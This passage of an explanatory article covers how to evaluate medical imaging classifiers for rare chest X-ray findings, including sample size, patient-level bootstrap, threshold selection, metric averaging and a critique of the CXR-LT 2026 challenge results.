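The best-known rule for sample size comes from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. They drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and tested how accurately they could measure the performance of six published models at each size. They recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. At a prevalence of 2%, that means 5,000 to 10,000 X-rays.

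Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predicted risks are spread. They propose separate calculations for the observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration slope, AUROC and net benefit. For each measure, researchers choose an interval width and calculate how many patients it requires, and the study needs the largest of the four numbers. They must first guess the prevalence, the AUROC and the distribution of predicted risks, usually from the study that developed the model. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) replaces these single guesses with ranges of plausible values.

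For the observed-to-expected ratio, the formula is

n = (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm. An interval from about 0.9 to 1.1 requires an SE of 0.051. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, applied this method to deaths, with an assumed rate of 2%, and arrived at 18,839 patients. At a prevalence of 50%, the same formula gives 385.

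The other calculations give smaller numbers for the three-score classifier.

| Measure | Width of the 95% interval | X-rays needed | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 1,480 | 30 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 2,750 | 55 |
| Sensitivity at setting A | 10 percentage points | 6,900 | 138 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.005 | 11,100 | 223 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.2 | 18,839 | 377 |

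(The AUROC row uses a formula by Newcombe, which *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) shows how to solve directly for the number of patients.)

A study that is large enough for AUROC can therefore be far too small for calibration. But the choice of interval width is a matter of judgement, and a width of 0.2 is strict for a rare finding. If the ratio's interval ran from 0.8 to 1.25, an average predicted risk of 2% would correspond to an actual rate between 1.6% and 2.5%. That may be precise enough for most decisions, and requires only about 3,800 X-rays.

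Calibration curves need more patients than a single ratio does, because each part of the curve depends on the patients with predicted risks near that point. Riley and colleagues took a COVID-19 model, assumed that its predictions were correct, and drew 100 random samples of 100 patients, with about 43 in each sample deteriorating. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the curves showed observed rates from 0 to about 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%. A researcher with only one of these samples could easily have concluded that the model needed correcting.

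### Resampling by patient

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for almost any measure. The researcher draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the measure. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models, the researcher should calculate the measure for both on each resample and record the difference, because the same difficult cases affect both models' results.

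Each draw should include all of a patient's images. Suppose 20 positive X-rays come from five patients with four nearly identical images each. Resampling images treats them as 20 independent cases and makes the interval for sensitivity about half as wide as it should be. Image-level resampling is still common. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, the competition on early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, kept every negative image in each of its 1,000 resamples and drew positive images until there was one for every 100 negatives. This keeps the prevalence realistic but still counts images from the same patient as separate evidence.

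With very few positives, the bootstrap stops working for average precision. Each positive is missing from 37% of resamples, and if the test set has only one, average precision is undefined in those resamples. When a positive is included, it appears 1.6 times on average, and the duplicates raise average precision. A single positive ranked 50th gives an average precision of 1/50, or 0.02, while two copies give 2/51, or 0.039. The resampled values therefore tend to be too high, and the original estimate can fall near the bottom of its own interval.

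### Fixing thresholds on separate data

A study needs three groups of patients: one to train the model, one to choose the threshold and make any other adjustments, and one to test the result. Choosing the threshold on the test patients inflates F1 and similar measures, as the example of the two identical programs showed.

The patients used for choosing the threshold must also include enough positives. Suppose developers want 90% sensitivity and have 20 positives for tuning, so they set the threshold at the 18th-highest score among them. On new patients from the same population, sensitivity would average 86% and could easily be anywhere from 68% to 97%. With 200 positives, the range would be about 85% to 93%.

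Much of this problem disappears if clinicians set the threshold from their exchange rate, as Van Calster and colleagues recommend. There is then no threshold to search for, so the tuning patients are needed only to check and correct calibration.

The Barrett's competition reported positive predictive value at 90% sensitivity, with the threshold chosen using the test images. This treats all competitors alike, but a hospital must set its threshold before it knows its patients' diagnoses, so it shouldn't expect the same result.

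*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) defines data leakage as the accidental use of development data in the evaluation, and says that no participant should be in both datasets. Putting one X-ray of a patient in the development data and another in the evaluation data breaks this rule, even if they were taken a year apart.

### Averaging over many findings

Most chest X-ray programs score many findings at once, and papers tend to reduce the results to one average. A macro average is the mean of the findings' separate scores, so every finding has equal weight. A micro average is computed from the true positives, false positives and false negatives added up across all findings, so common findings dominate it.

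| | Common finding | Rare finding | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 2,000 | 200 | | |
| True positives | 1,800 | 20 | | |
| False positives | 200 | 20 | | |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 10% | 83% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

The program misses 90% of the patients with the rare finding, but its micro F1 is 0.86. Its macro F1 of 0.53 is low enough to suggest a problem. But if the program also detected 13 other findings with the same F1 as the common one, its macro F1 would rise to 0.85 and hide the failure too.

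Micro-averaged AUROC is worse because it compares scores for different findings. If a program gave every X-ray a risk of 20% for the common finding and 2% for the rare one, its scores would not distinguish between patients. Its AUROC would be 0.5 for each finding but 0.73 after pooling, only because it scores the common finding higher.

Macro averages give a finding with one positive as much weight as a finding with 500, so luck with a few images can decide the result.

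### The CXR-LT benchmark

CXR-LT is a series of competitions on "long-tailed" chest X-ray data, in which a few findings are common and most are rare. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Teams trained their models on 142,928 images from PadChest, a Spanish dataset whose labels come from radiology reports. The main test used 1,400 images that radiologists had labelled for 30 categories, including "normal".

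The organizers ranked teams by mean average precision (mAP), the macro average over the 30 categories. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) says they chose mAP because imbalance can heavily inflate AUROC, a claim that McDermott and colleagues dispute. The secondary measures were mean AUROC, F1, precision, recall and ECE, with a fixed threshold of 0.5 for F1.

| | CVMAIL x MIHL | Cool Peace | VIU | Bibimbap-Bueno |
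|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.585 | 0.483 | 0.460 | 0.430 |
| 95% interval | 0.540–0.621 | 0.473–0.543 | 0.437–0.532 | 0.396–0.487 |
| AUROC | 0.926 | 0.919 | 0.883 | 0.875 |
| F1 | 0.352 | 0.316 | 0.450 | 0.248 |
| Recall | 30% | 27% | 51% | 21% |
| mAP, six rarest findings | 0.826 | 0.328 | 0.381 | 0.347 |
| mAP, other 24 categories | 0.525 | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.450 |

The winner, CVMAIL x MIHL, has a large lead over Cool Peace, but 97% of it comes from the six rarest findings. The two teams are practically level on the other 24. Hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung) and emphysema alone account for 60% of the lead. For hydropneumothorax, the winner has a perfect average precision of 1.000, Bibimbap-Bueno has 0.167, and the other four teams in the detailed results have 0.013, 0.009, 0.008 and 0.003. We would expect these values if the test set had a single positive image, which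 the winner ranked 1st and Bibimbap-Bueno 6th. The winner may be better at rare findings, but there are too few images to establish this.

The confidence intervals don't reveal this problem, because every resample that includes the hydropneumothorax image gives the winner a perfect score for that finding, and resamples without the image leave the finding out of the average. Dong and colleagues also resampled by image. The interval for Cool Peace starts only 0.01 below its estimate and ends 0.06 above it, probably because duplicated positives bias it upward.

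VIU has the best F1 despite its lower mAP and AUROC. In *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a better operating threshold. Since every team had to use a threshold of 0.5, the F1 column mostly reflects where 0.5 falls on each model's score scale.

The calibration results look wrong. Dong and colleagues report an ECE of 0.92 for the winner. The findings have an average prevalence of about 6%, so an error that large would require predicted risks close to 100% for nearly every image. But the winner's model gave a risk of 50% or more to only 30% of positives. The organizers may have compared the model's confidence in its more likely answer, which was usually "absent", with the rate at which the finding was present. A typical confidence of 98% would then give an error of about 0.92.

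During the development phase, 23 teams made 2,475 submissions and saw their scores immediately, so they could tune their models to those images. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), the winning team's paper, reproduces the development leaderboard. The winner's mAP was almost the same in development (0.583) as on the final test, but Nikhil Rao Sulake's fell from 0.522 to 0.395. Three other entrants fell from about 0.53 to 0.058, with AUROCs of 0.50 on the final test. Nobody has explained their drop to chance, which looks more like a technical mistake, such as predictions in the wrong order, than too much tuning.

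In a smaller task, models had to recognize six findings for which they had seen no labels. All 384 test images had at least one of the six, and 71% showed scoliosis, a curved spine. Random scores would therefore get an average precision of about 0.71 for scoliosis. The winner's 0.878 is only about 0.17 above chance, and the third-placed team's 0.606 is below it. For infarction, which had three positives, chance is about 0.01. A mean of average precisions with such different baselines isn't meaningful.

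A table of all findings, with the number of positives beside each result, would avoid most of these problems. The 2024 round also reported false-negative rates for critical findings, so a dangerous failure is less likely to go unnoticed in an average.

### Where the recommendations differ

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the published version of the review by Van Calster and colleagues, lists four essentials: AUROC, a calibration plot, a clinical utility measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures on two criteria: whether the measure is proper, and whether it either reflects only statistical performance or correctly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and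 F1 meets neither. In the preprint, they warn against all 15 measures that fail at least one criterion, including AUPRC. They allow sensitivity with specificity, or the two predictive values together, as additional descriptive information.

Flores and colleagues choose the measure based on the type of decision. They ask whether a hospital can decide about each patient independently or has a fixed number of places, and whether it knows the threshold or the number of places in advance.

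| | Independent decisions | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number known | Net benefit | Precision or recall among the top K |
| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, AUPRC |

(Their table also lists accuracy alongside net benefit, as a special case of it that they consider unrealistic.)

Both groups recommend net benefit when the threshold is known. They disagree about AUROC mainly because they have different purposes. Flores and colleagues want one number for choosing a model, and AUROC is a poor choice for independent decisions because the model's own scores determine how AUROC weights errors. Van Calster and colleagues want to describe a model and find out how to improve it. A low AUROC is a reason to look for better predictors, and a poor calibration plot is a reason to recalibrate. They consider the Brier score less informative than separate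 results for discrimination and calibration, though useful for comparing models on the same patients. Flores and colleagues reply that nobody can combine an AUROC and an ECE into a decision, whereas the Brier score and log loss split into calibration and discrimination parts on a common scale.

*Metrics Reloaded* (2024), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis, uses decision trees to choose measures that suit the features of a task. The Barrett's competition followed these recommendations and reported AUROC, AUPRC and the positive predictive value at 90% sensitivity, but not calibration or net benefit. *Metrics Reloaded* disagrees with Van Calster and colleagues partly because it also covers programs that locate lesions, for which nobody can count true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues make no claims about those programs. The competition classified whole images, so this difference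 in scope doesn't explain its choice of AUPRC.

In June 2026, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, called for average net benefit or a "local" (partial) AUROC over clinically sensible thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues would accept the net benefit but reject the partial AUROC. The editorial also criticizes results without confidence intervals and the routine use of a 0.5 cutoff. It notes that the Matthews coefficient varies with prevalence "despite its reputation for robustness", a reputation that owes much to papers Jurman co-wrote.

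The reporting guidelines mostly leave the choice of measure to researchers. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, asks authors to justify their sample size and measures, explain how they chose any threshold, and give confidence intervals. Authors who corrected for class imbalance must also say why, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased, describes these corrections as "often wrongly used". It has 16 questions about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it.

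Regulators are no more specific. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures they used, but it doesn't specify which measures to use. US rules for X-ray triage software call for evidence of diagnostic accuracy, with enough cases from important patient groups to calculate confidence intervals. The field may agree on how to define the measures before it agrees on which ones to use. According to *AI Metrics Taxonomy Aims to Standardise Medical Evaluation*, a 2026 project called ROADMAP has defined 207 measures in a form that software can read.

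### What papers report

Flores and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku in their survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). The percentages are shares of the papers with binary classifiers.

| | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUROC | not given | not given | 78.8% |
| AUPRC | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

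Papers at the health conference were about three times as likely as ICML papers to report AUPRC. The main pattern held with a larger model, and the researchers checked a handful of papers themselves.

Flores and colleagues also conclude that fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss. This figure is less reliable because, although they prompted the model to look for the Brier score and net benefit, the list of measures allowed in its final summary included neither. Both are probably rare at these conferences, but the survey was poorly designed for counting them.

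### A sample report

The report below is for the hypothetical three-score classifier. It covers the four essentials of Van Calster and colleagues, using tables instead of plots, and adds the four counts so readers can calculate F1 or any other threshold measure.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Move flagged X-rays to the front of the reading queue. Radiologists read all X-rays either way. |
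| Threshold | 5%, or up to 19 false positives per true positive. Five radiologists agreed on it before the test, with 2% to 10% as the plausible range. |
| Test patients | 10,000 consecutive patients with one X-ray each, at two hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Diagnosis | Two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Positives | 200 (2.0%; 95% interval 1.7% to 2.3%) |
| AUROC | 0.926 (0.903 to 0.948) |
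| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15) |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.08) |
| Brier score | 0.0130, against 0.0196 for predicting 2% for everyone |
| Counts at 5% | 180 true positives, 980 false positives, 20 false negatives, 8,820 true negatives |
| Sensitivity | 90% (85% to 93%) |
| Specificity | 90.0% (89.4% to 90.6%) |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% (13.5% to 17.7%), or about 4% where prevalence is 0.5% |
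| Net benefit | 0.0160 at a 2% threshold, 0.0128 at 5%, 0.0109 at 10%. Flagging everyone: 0, −0.0316 and −0.0889. Flagging nobody: 0. |
| Weakest subgroup | Portable X-rays: 34 of 40 positives flagged (85%; 71% to 93%) |

The ratio and slope are exactly 1 here because the example sets the predicted risks equal to the observed rates. A real model would not have these exact values. Since the classifier gives only three possible scores, one small table can replace both the calibration plot and the plot of predicted risks.

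| Predicted risk | Patients | Observed rate | Share of positives | Share of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 218 | 55% (48% to 62%) | 60% | 1% |
| 6.4% | 942 | 6.4% (5.0% to 8.1%) | 30% | 9% |
| 0.23% | 8,840 | 0.23% (0.15% to 0.35%) | 10% | 90% |

The 5% threshold lies at the edge of the interval for the 942 patients in the middle row. Even with 200 positives, the hospital can't be quite sure that moving those patients up the queue is worth the delay to everyone else.
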